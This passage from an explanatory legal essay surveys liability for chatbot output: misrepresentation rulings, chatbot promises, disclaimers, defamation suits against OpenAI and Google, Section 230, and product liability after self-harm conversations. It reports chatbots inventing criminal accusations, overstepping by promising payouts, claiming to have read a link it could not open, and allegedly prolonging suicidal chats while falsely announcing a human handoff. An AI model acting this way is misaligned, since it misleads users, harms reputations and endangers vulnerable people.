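Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by statistical calculation, so no human decided its answers. It added that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material from the company's website. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set its limits, which was enough to make the answers the company's own conduct. They compared the chatbot to an online contract generator, which Germany's highest civil court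 had already treated as its operator's conduct even though nobody reviewed each document.

After the warning letter, Aesthetify took the chatbot offline, added an instruction to respond neutrally to questions about specialists, and installed a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges reasoned that because the company could fix the problem so easily, it had been in control all along. They added that the company would have lost even if the law had required carelessness, because a prospective patient was bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could have installed the same safeguards before launch. They did not decide whether the company would be liable if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

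An American company might worry less about such use of its repairs, because federal rules of evidence bar claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence. But the rules allow that evidence to prove control if the company disputes it, so a firm that denies it controlled its chatbot may make the evidence admissible.

The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In a commentary in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel takes the judgment to mean that, at least under unfair-competition law, whoever puts a chatbot on a website bears the risk of its false answers, even if the underlying data were correct. On this reading, the operator's liability for the chatbot's statements is close to strict liability.

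English law may be slightly more lenient towards firms. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel, published a statement on AI and liability. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the statement concludes that a firm may be liable for negligent misstatement if it has adopted, authorised or held out what the AI produced. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the statement as guidance without legal force. Liability is more likely where a firm presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, according to the law firm Freshfields. Almost every customer-service chatbot is presented this way, but the customer would still have to prove carelessness.

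### Agents that shop for the customer

Purchasing agents also raise the question of attribution, but here the customer brings the software. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that logs in to a user's Amazon account and buys things at the user's direction. Amazon sued under laws against unauthorised computer access, and in March 2026 a district court granted it a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

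In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The court staff's summary of *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) states that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and acknowledged that there is little or no case law on who is responsible for AI agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that no other federal appeals court had yet considered how federal computer-access law applies to such agents.

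The ruling is about access to computers, so it does not settle who pays if the assistant orders the wrong washing machine. If courts applied its reasoning to such disputes, the purchase would probably count as the customer's, because the customer directed it. The same reasoning suggests that a company is responsible when its own support chatbot gives a wrong answer, because the company decides what the chatbot is for and which documents it uses, while the customer only asks a question.

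### California's AB 316

California has put the rule against blaming the AI into a statute, AB 316, which became law in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both developers and deployers.

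Few defendants had tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found none who had succeeded with it. Its only example of an attempt was Moffatt, which it took from a news report that attributed Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument to the airline itself.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that under the bill courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this point, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

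The claimant therefore still has to prove the whole case. The phone company could not argue in a Californian court that its chatbot acted alone, but it could show that it had tested thousands of questions about exit fees and had no reason to expect this error. It could also blame a change the developer had made to the model. AB 316 adds little to the pressure negligence law already puts on firms to prevent false answers, but it makes records of testing more important, because they support the defences that remain.

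### When a chatbot makes a promise

A misrepresentation concerns a fact, such as what the cancellation policy is. If the chatbot writes "we will waive your fee", that is a promise, and the customer may have a claim in contract. The difference can decide whether the customer recovers the fee. For a misrepresentation, courts try to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, so someone who would have had to cancel and pay the fee anyway gets nothing. For a broken contract, courts try to put customers where they would have been if the company had kept its promise, so the same person gets the fee back.

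To decide whether a company meant to be bound, courts generally look at how a reasonable reader would understand its words, not at what its managers privately intended. The customer must also give or promise something in return. A contract can form without a human at the company seeing the exchange, as routinely happens on automated websites. The usual obstacle is an offer that is too good to be true, because a customer who knows, or clearly should know, that an offer is a mistake normally cannot enforce it.

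Two incidents from 2026 fall on opposite sides of that line, though neither led to a ruling. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* starts from a Reddit post whose author reported that a chatbot had offered a customer 80% off and that the customer had then placed an order for more than £8,000. If the story is true, the business has a good argument that the customer must have suspected a mistake, because the discount was so large.

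The other incident happened at BMW Toronto. Harris (2026), in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, reported that Zack Giacomelli asked the dealership to buy back his car and got a text from "Quinn", a chatbot, offering the amount he still owed on his car loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the press took an interest. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, puts the extra cost at $5,000. Giacomelli would have had a respectable claim, because a customer would not recognise a buyback price in that range as an error and the chatbot had a human name, but press coverage led to a settlement before any court ruled.

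In December 2025, a Chinese court held that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind its provider, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A user of a general-purpose chatbot had asked about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. The chatbot stood by its answer, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court reasoned that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, that the provider had not set it up to offer compensation, and that the user could not reasonably have taken the text for a commitment.

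The court tied its conclusion to the circumstances of the case, which differ from those of a customer-service chatbot. The phone company uses its chatbot to tell customers what it will and won't charge, so a promise about the exit fee looks much more like the company's own decision than a chatbot's wager about a campus does.

### When a disclaimer defeats reliance

The same three courts and tribunals offer some guidance on disclaimers, but they disagree. Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check. The judges in Hamm knew of no evidence for this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that another German court rejected a similar argument from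 Google in June 2026, in a case about AI summaries of search results.

The Hangzhou court gave disclaimers more weight. The provider had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and the court held that these fulfilled the provider's duty to disclose the service's limits, which was part of its duty of care. The court separately found that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, but it based that finding on the uncertain nature of AI output and how people generally regard such output, not on the notices. Warnings also helped the developer in the American defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.

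These outcomes differ mostly because the chatbots had different purposes. A general-purpose chatbot gets questions on every subject, and the Hangzhou court thought current technology could not check every answer for accuracy. A reader can also see that its maker has no special knowledge of a particular campus. The phone company wrote its own cancellation terms and can be expected to know them, so a warning that its information may be wrong is much less convincing. Even the Hangzhou court wanted a conspicuous warning at the relevant moment, not just a general notice, where personal safety or property was at stake.

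No court has yet compared different notices on a company's own chatbot, but the reasoning in these cases allows some predictions for the exit fee:

- "AI can make mistakes", in small type under the chat window, would probably not defeat the claim. It gives the customer no reason to doubt this answer in particular.
- "You must give thirty days' notice and prove that you are moving", directly below the "yes", probably would. By then the company has more or less corrected the answer.
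- "This assistant cannot waive fees", shown before the chat begins, should defeat most claims that the chatbot promised a waiver. It is less useful if the chatbot misstates the policy, because the customer is not asking for an exception.

A company may also cite its contract in its defence. Air Canada tried to rely on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not consider them. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, reproduces a colleague's question about whether the terms included an entire-agreement clause, which says that only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. Nobody has had to answer that question. A business customer with its own lawyers would find it harder to avoid such a clause. Freshfields also notes that English courts may reduce damages where claimants contributed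 to their own loss, particularly in commercial dealings.

### What firms gain by responding

For the phone company, the obvious response is to check each draft answer against its cancellation terms. How much legal protection this brings depends on the rule. Under negligent misrepresentation, proof of a working check would show reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence of such care, while the Hangzhou provider won partly by documenting several layers of guardrails. Under the Hamm court's approach, diligence is no excuse, so a company should shift effort from documenting its checks to reducing its error rate.

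Where liability depends on fault, records can help a firm defend itself. After the Hangzhou judgment, Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* advised AI providers to keep a "litigation-ready compliance record" with incident logs and dated versions of their warnings. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* likewise lists record-keeping and disclaimers among the practical safeguards for English disputes. Records can also help engineers find errors, but a firm can keep excellent records without fixing the errors.

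Narrowing the subjects a chatbot can discuss reduces both harm and liability but makes the chatbot less useful. Aesthetify's filter stopped the false claims about its directors. But the company had also correctly advertised that some of its doctors were specialists, and a chatbot that cannot use the word cannot tell patients this. BMW Toronto set a narrower restriction. According to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026), it now leaves such transactions to humans.

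A disclaimer costs almost nothing, so it is worth adding even if it rarely works. In the earlier example, the phone company spends $11,000 a year on claims. A notice that defeated only one claim in ten would save the company $1,100 a year, even if it prevented no losses.

Paying small claims promptly is often cheaper than contesting them. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The airline eventually paid four times as much and became the standard example of chatbot failure. If the phone company refunded the $600 to each of the ten customers who complain, it could cut its yearly cost from $11,000 to about $6,000. The other 490 customers would still lose a total of $294,000. Refunds do more good if staff treat each complaint as a report of a wrong answer and correct that answer for everyone.

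The company can also withdraw the chatbot, as Aesthetify did for a time. This ends the chatbot's errors, but customers still need answers, and the company is also responsible for what its staff tell them. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt spoke by telephone to an Air Canada employee, who quoted a price. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying after travel.

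## False statements about other people: defamation and immunity

A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. Suppose the phone company's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a local repair shop has been convicted of fraud. The shop's owner did not rely on the answer, so misrepresentation law does not help. The owner's claim is instead for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation.

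### What a defamed person must prove

The details vary between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove publication, falsity, fault and injury.

Publication means the statement reached at least one person other than its subject, so one customer reading one answer is enough. Proving publication can be hard because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, writes a new answer each time and usually shows it to only one person. The statement must also be a false assertion of fact, not an opinion, and a minor error is not enough. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a real conviction has probably not defamed anyone.

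A private person suing for defamation normally has to show that the publisher was negligent. A public figure has to show "actual malice", a standard that dates from the Supreme Court's ruling in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require ill will. The standard also applies to people who are prominent only in a particular debate, if the statement concerns that debate.

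Actual malice is hard to apply to chatbots because it depends on what somebody knew, and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, pointed out that the knowledge has to be the company's, not the AI's. A company that has never heard of the claimant can hardly have known that an answer about them was false, but it can less easily claim ignorance once the claimant has complained.

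Injury can be a lost contract, harm to reputation or distress. Many states presume damage from some accusations, such as committing a serious crime, under a rule called defamation per se.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links, but it produced a summary after he tried repeatedly. In this summary, Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and the lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

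Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the complaint. He established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three separate grounds for the decision.

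The first concerned whether a reader could reasonably take the words to describe actual facts, which is the test under Georgia law. Cason applied it to a reader in Riehl's position. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned of false answers. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT produce made-up answers before, and he did not believe this one either. The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI, but they were only part of the evidence about an unusually well-informed reader. Walters would have had a much stronger argument if the reader had never seen the complaint and had no reason to doubt the summary.

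The second ground was fault. Georgia measures a publisher's care against what a reasonable publisher with ordinary professional skill would do. Walters presented no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have used or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not rebut this. His lawyer argued instead that "a prudent man" would not release a system that invents false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability. Walters had not proved negligence, and he needed to prove actual malice because he was at least a limited public figure on gun rights.

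Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can get them.

Evidence of carelessness would have had to be more specific than the fact that ChatGPT makes things up. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, and then described the linked material. An engineer might have testified that OpenAI could have checked the draft answer against a record of what the system had read, and might have estimated the cost of doing so. A claimant today could cite the good results for this method in *Tool Receipts*, but a court would still have to judge OpenAI's conduct in 2023 by what was feasible then.

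Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the case was too weak to learn much from. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Smaller developers may find that standard harder to meet. He also observes that if disclaimers alone defeated liability, bringing such cases would be pointless.

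The ruling gives a developer credit for its efforts relative to those of its competitors and does not depend on how often ChatGPT falsely accuses people. The ruling therefore rewards spending on accuracy, but a company also needs an expert who can describe that spending to a judge.

### Starbuck v. Google

In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let Walters's case against OpenAI continue, without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. OpenAI won sixteen months later. *Starbuck v. Google* has only reached the motion-to-dismiss stage. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion on 24 July 2026, so everything that follows about Google's conduct is an allegation.

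Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, took this sequence of events from his complaint:

| Date | What Starbuck alleges |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard links him to a white supremacist. He complains on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacts him the same day. |
| February 2024 | Google merges Bard into Gemini. He complains on X again. The employee writes that she tried to help without success and has handed in her resignation. |
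| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sends two letters, which Google's legal department receives. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI produces the 22 statements in the lawsuit, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. |
| 22 October 2025 | He sues. |

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements. Adams found his account sufficient for now because he described two people who had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to accept the AI's output about its own conduct while rejecting its output about him. Adams replied that the output about its conduct might be true, and that she could not assume otherwise at this stage.

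She took the same approach to Google's warnings. The complaint did not mention any and Google had supplied no exhibit, so she could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. *Walters* did not help Google because Cason had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, whereas the lack of such proof had been one of OpenAI's better arguments in Georgia.

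The most important part of the opinion concerns notice. For this motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Because a company's knowledge is spread over thousands of employees, he must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Google argued that letters to its lawyers do not show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing the output, and she knew of no binding rule requiring Starbuck to write to the engineers.

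Adams then described one way he might win. He would have to prove that the letters identified the same 22 statements, that they reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Neither side gave Adams the letters, so she did not know whether they mentioned any of these accusations. Both letters also predate all 22 statements, so they could have identified these accusations only if the AI had already been making them. If the letters complained only about other falsehoods, Google could argue that it had no warning of these.

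Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but refused to disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Such a confession is weak evidence of actual malice, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its own design without access to the facts. The letters, and any internal messages Google's staff wrote after receiving them, are likely to matter far more.

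Finally, Google argued that Starbuck had not shown damage, as the law of Tennessee, his home state, requires. Adams held that Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough.

At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, whereas federal courts require something closer to probable. Google had also assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is ultimately viable. The decision still gives Google a reason to settle, because discovery is expensive and may turn up embarrassing emails. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal.

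### AI answers in search results

Google also places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. Someone who reads one may not have meant to consult an AI, which can weaken a defence based on readers' scepticism.

James Keene alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Keene had gone to prison for a drug offence and helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. Google told the court in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from reading Overviews as fact, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported.

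Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let Keene sue over three of the four statements in his complaint. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the September ruling. Keene's lawyers had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so Durkin left the dispute over whether one appeared for later. He saw little resemblance to *Walters*, because a person who looks up someone's net worth on Google wants facts. He also rejected the argument that the link to Wikipedia made the false statement harmless. A citation suggests that the summary reflects the source, and many readers will not check. On that reasoning, a company that adds citations without checking that the sources support the text may weaken its legal position.

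Keene complained to Google three times in 2025 and says that it apologised each time. In October 2026 he filed an amended complaint with newer examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), which also reports that he has to prove actual malice. The examples differ in strength:

- In June 2026 an Overview allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. He had complained about the same claim a year earlier, so this is fairly good evidence that Google failed to act on what it knew.
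- In September an Overview allegedly called him a former drug "kingpin". If he had never complained about that description, Google can say that it did not know it was false.
- Another September Overview reported a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene did receive ten years for a drug conspiracy, in 1997, so the dispute is mainly about the weapons.

A company that corrects only the exact sentence in a complaint still risks liability if its chatbot repeats the claim in different words. A chatbot can reword a claim in many ways, and courts have not yet decided how many of those versions one complaint covers.

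Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a simpler case. According to PPC Land, its customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024, and some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The company says that none of the sources Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained the error.

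The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit against Google as considerably stronger than earlier cases, because Wolf River has evidence of lost business and appears not to be a public figure. If Wolf River is a private figure, it may need to prove only negligence, and it could win without having warned Google first. Google would then benefit more from improving its AI's general accuracy than it does in a dispute with a celebrity.

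So far, the reported court dispute has been over which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court 87 days after receiving a letter that put Wolf River's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The deadline was 30 days, so in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Wolf River has since estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court had tested those figures when the case went back, but a company facing claims of that size might take one business's complaint more seriously than hundreds of small customer losses.

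### The Munich injunction

A German court has ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews. Users who searched for either company together with "scam", a word suggested by Google's autocomplete, saw an Overview confirming that the company had dubious business practices and describing subscription traps. The Overview had confused the publishers with other firms. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in early 2026, but Google did not correct the summary, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

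Google relied on the protection that German case law and the EU's Digital Services Act give to search engines. A search engine that passively lists other people's content is liable only if it learns of an obvious violation and fails to act. The Munich Regional Court held that this protection did not apply because an Overview is separate content that Google itself creates (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). The court told Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

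Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, told PPC Land that the court also relied on Google's control of the technology and on the fact that an ordinary search for the company's name did not produce similar claims. The judges also thought people need search engines to find their way around the internet, but do not need Overviews in the same way.

The order does not depend on what anyone at Google knew, because German law does not require fault when a claimant asks only for an order to stop. A public apology or a long record of accuracy work would not have defeated it. But such an order covers particular statements and does not carry the large damages that American claimants demand. Helberger called the decision preliminary. Google publicly contested it (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*) and announced an appeal.

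### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review of the repair shop on the phone company's forum, the shop can sue the customer but not the company. Courts have applied this protection even when the company knew about the post and left it up.

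Section 230 immunity for text that a company's own chatbot generates depends on who provided the information. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

One argument for immunity is that a language model rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request. Courts have accepted a similar argument for search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together fragments of two adjacent court records, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, because shortening a page automatically did not make Google its author. A more practical argument is that, without immunity,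 a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss named people at all, including politicians whose records voters want to check.

The case against immunity is stronger when the model invents something. Keene and Wolf River both allege that the cited sources did not contain the accusation, and the lawsuit that Riehl asked about did not mention Walters. The defamatory part came only from the company's system. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses the question, also takes the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

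The defendants' choices support the same conclusion. OpenAI won against Walters on three grounds, and Google made three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, but none of these was immunity. An AI company may also argue that its output is protected speech, as Character.AI did in *Garcia*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But defamation law already provides some of that protection through the actual-malice standard.

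A firm has a stronger claim to immunity when its chatbot accurately quotes a false newspaper article, because the newspaper provided the false statement. Advertising falls in between, because the advertiser and the platform may share the writing. *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) concerned AI-written advertisements. If an advertiser promises a guaranteed return and the platform's software only shortens the sentence, the promise is still the advertiser's. If the software adds the guarantee, the platform has helped create the misleading part, and the wording of Section 230 gives it much less protection.

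This distinction could influence how companies build chatbots. Quoting a source is legally safer than summarising it and avoids errors in the summary, though readers may find quotations less convenient.

Section 230 immunity would also let a company ignore a complaint like the repair shop's letter without becoming liable. Without immunity, that letter may be the best evidence against the company.

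### What these rules reward

OpenAI's general work on accuracy helped it on both negligence and actual malice. Goldman reads the Walters ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against false output cannot have acted with actual malice, though that reading might not hold if the company had received repeated complaints about false output concerning one person. To benefit, a company must be able to prove that its precautions match those of its competitors. Doing more than that helps less, because the court looked for ordinary professional care.

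Disclaimers are cheaper, but their value depends on the reader and the product. They worked when the reader was a journalist who had seen ChatGPT make things up, but they have not been tested with readers who typed a name into a search engine. Adams and Durkin both wanted to know which notice had appeared, so a company benefits from logging what each user saw as well as from writing the notice.

For claims by public figures, a fast response to a named person's complaint probably brings the most legal protection per dollar. It can prevent what Starbuck and Keene allege, that the statements continued after the company knew about them. Unlike a newspaper, which can correct one article, a chatbot company has to change what its system will write next time. Staff would need to verify the complaint, ask the chatbot about the person in many different ways, add a correction or a filter, and test again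 after each new version of the model. The bluntest filter blocks every mention of the person's name, including in true statements. Even a serious attempt can fail. Starbuck complained that Meta's fixes had not worked, and the law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that preventing such errors is an "honestly difficult problem".

A hypothetical example shows how narrow this incentive is. Suppose a chatbot makes damaging false statements about 1,000 public figures a year, and 20 of them find out and complain. Handling each complaint properly costs $3,000, so the company can spend $60,000 to deal with the people best placed to prove actual malice. A general check that prevents 80% of the false statements costs $1 million and would protect 800 people. Most of them would never have learned what the chatbot wrote, and they would have struggled to prove actual malice without having warned the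 company. If the 1,000 were private businesses like Wolf River, the general check would be worth more to the company, because each could sue for negligence without complaining first.

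## Harmful conversations: product liability and negligence

A conversation with a chatbot can hurt the user even if every statement in it is true. A companion chatbot may respond to someone who says life is not worth living with sympathy, agreement and another question, none of which is a false statement of fact. Misrepresentation and defamation do not cover this, so injured users and their families sue over how the company built the chatbot. They usually claim both product liability and negligence, because the courts have not settled which one fits. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and missing warnings under both strict liability and negligence.

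### Defective design, missing warnings and carelessness

States define a design defect differently. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the benefits justify the design. The jury considers how likely and serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

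Other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that the maker should have used. Claimants usually offer one even where the law does not require it, because it is the clearest way to show a jury that the harm was avoidable.

A missing safeguard can be the basis for a design-defect claim. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver whose pickup had left a mountain road argued that it was defective because electronic stability control was not standard equipment. The jury sided with Toyota after comparing the truck with and without the feature. A family can similarly argue that a chatbot was defective because it had no check for signs that a user was in crisis.

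A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker should have told people about a danger, even if the danger was unavoidable. The claimant has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. If a child was harmed, the person who would have acted on the warning is often a parent. Warnings protect companies less here than they do in the defamation cases, because American courts generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonable design change that would remove the danger.

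Negligence concerns the company's conduct, including how it tested the chatbot and why it launched when it did. Evidence that managers cut testing short is therefore central to a negligence claim, but only indirectly relevant to a strict liability claim, in which the jury judges the finished design.

The defendant in a negligence case may also deny that it owed the user a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. An AI company could compare its chatbot to those counsellors. The comparison is weaker if the user's family alleges that the chatbot made the danger worse rather than merely failed to help.

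### Redirecting or ending a conversation about self-harm

Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users who each send 50 messages a week. One user writes about wanting to die. The chatbot replies warmly and keeps the conversation going for weeks, and the user kills himself. His family argues that the company should have designed the chatbot to redirect or end such conversations.

A chatbot company could hardly deny that blocking a topic is technically possible. Filters that do this are common, and the parents of Adam Raine allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. Detecting danger in a conversation is harder. Just before his death, Sewell Setzer, the teenager in the *Garcia* case, wrote to a chatbot playing a fictional queen that he could "come home right now". A filter that checks one message at a time would not flag this, because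 the danger is only apparent from the earlier exchanges about suicide.

A separate check also has an advantage over training alone in long conversations, which people in distress often have. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

At the AWS price for filters, $0.90 per 1,000 questions, checking every message would cost a modest $2.3 million or so a year. That is $2.34 per user, while Character.AI's premium subscription cost $9.99 a month. If a court would award $10 million for a death, as in the earlier example, the filter passes the Hand test if it prevents one death roughly every four years.

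False alarms are a bigger problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In the example, that would be 1,500 people a week. If the filter detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it flags about 1,350 people in danger and 5,000 who are not. Nearly four in five flagged users would be false alarms, such as novelists, nurses, grieving relatives or people who used a figure of speech.

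How much this matters depends on what happens next:

| Change to the design | Yearly cost in the example | What users may lose | Why it might not have prevented the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number and continue | $2.3 million | Very little | The user may have ignored the number before |
| Refuse details of methods, stop any role-play and steer towards help | $2.3 million | Some fiction and frank discussion | The user may find the details elsewhere |
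| End the conversation | $2.3 million | Company, for someone who may have nobody else | The user may start a new chat or feel rejected |
| Have a person review each flagged conversation | $4.0 million | Privacy | The reviewer may be too late |

The last row assumes ten minutes per conversation at $30 an hour. Ending the conversation is the most drastic option and could be dangerous for someone who is alone at night. The family would probably do better to propose redirection, which costs the company the same and takes less away from the thousands of people the filter flags by mistake.

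Redirection must also work as designed. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died in 2025 aged 23, sued OpenAI. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT kept the conversation going instead of refusing or disengaging, and that it falsely announced a handoff to a human. A false handoff is arguably worse than none, because the user may wait for help that is not coming.

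### Proving that the safeguard would have helped

The family must then show that the missing safeguard caused the death, which in most cases means showing that the user would probably have lived if the company had used it. Suppose redirection would prevent three in ten such deaths. The chance that it would have saved any one user is then 30%, which falls short of "more likely than not". If courts relied only on that figure, every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for omitting a safeguard that would have saved many lives. If the safeguard would prevent six in ten, every family would win, and the company would also pay for the four deaths that would have happened anyway.

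Chat logs provide unusually detailed evidence about the individual user, so juries do not have to rely on averages. The logs may show that a user hesitated after one reply or followed a suggestion in the next, or that he had made up his mind before he opened the app. A company that keeps complete logs therefore preserves evidence for both sides.

Many courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the death. Courts make exceptions, for instance for hospitals and jails that have custody of the person. No court has yet decided after a trial whether a chatbot company's conduct falls within an exception.

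### What other companies do

The company might reply that no competitor redirects users in the way the family proposes, but Learned Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have picked up the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

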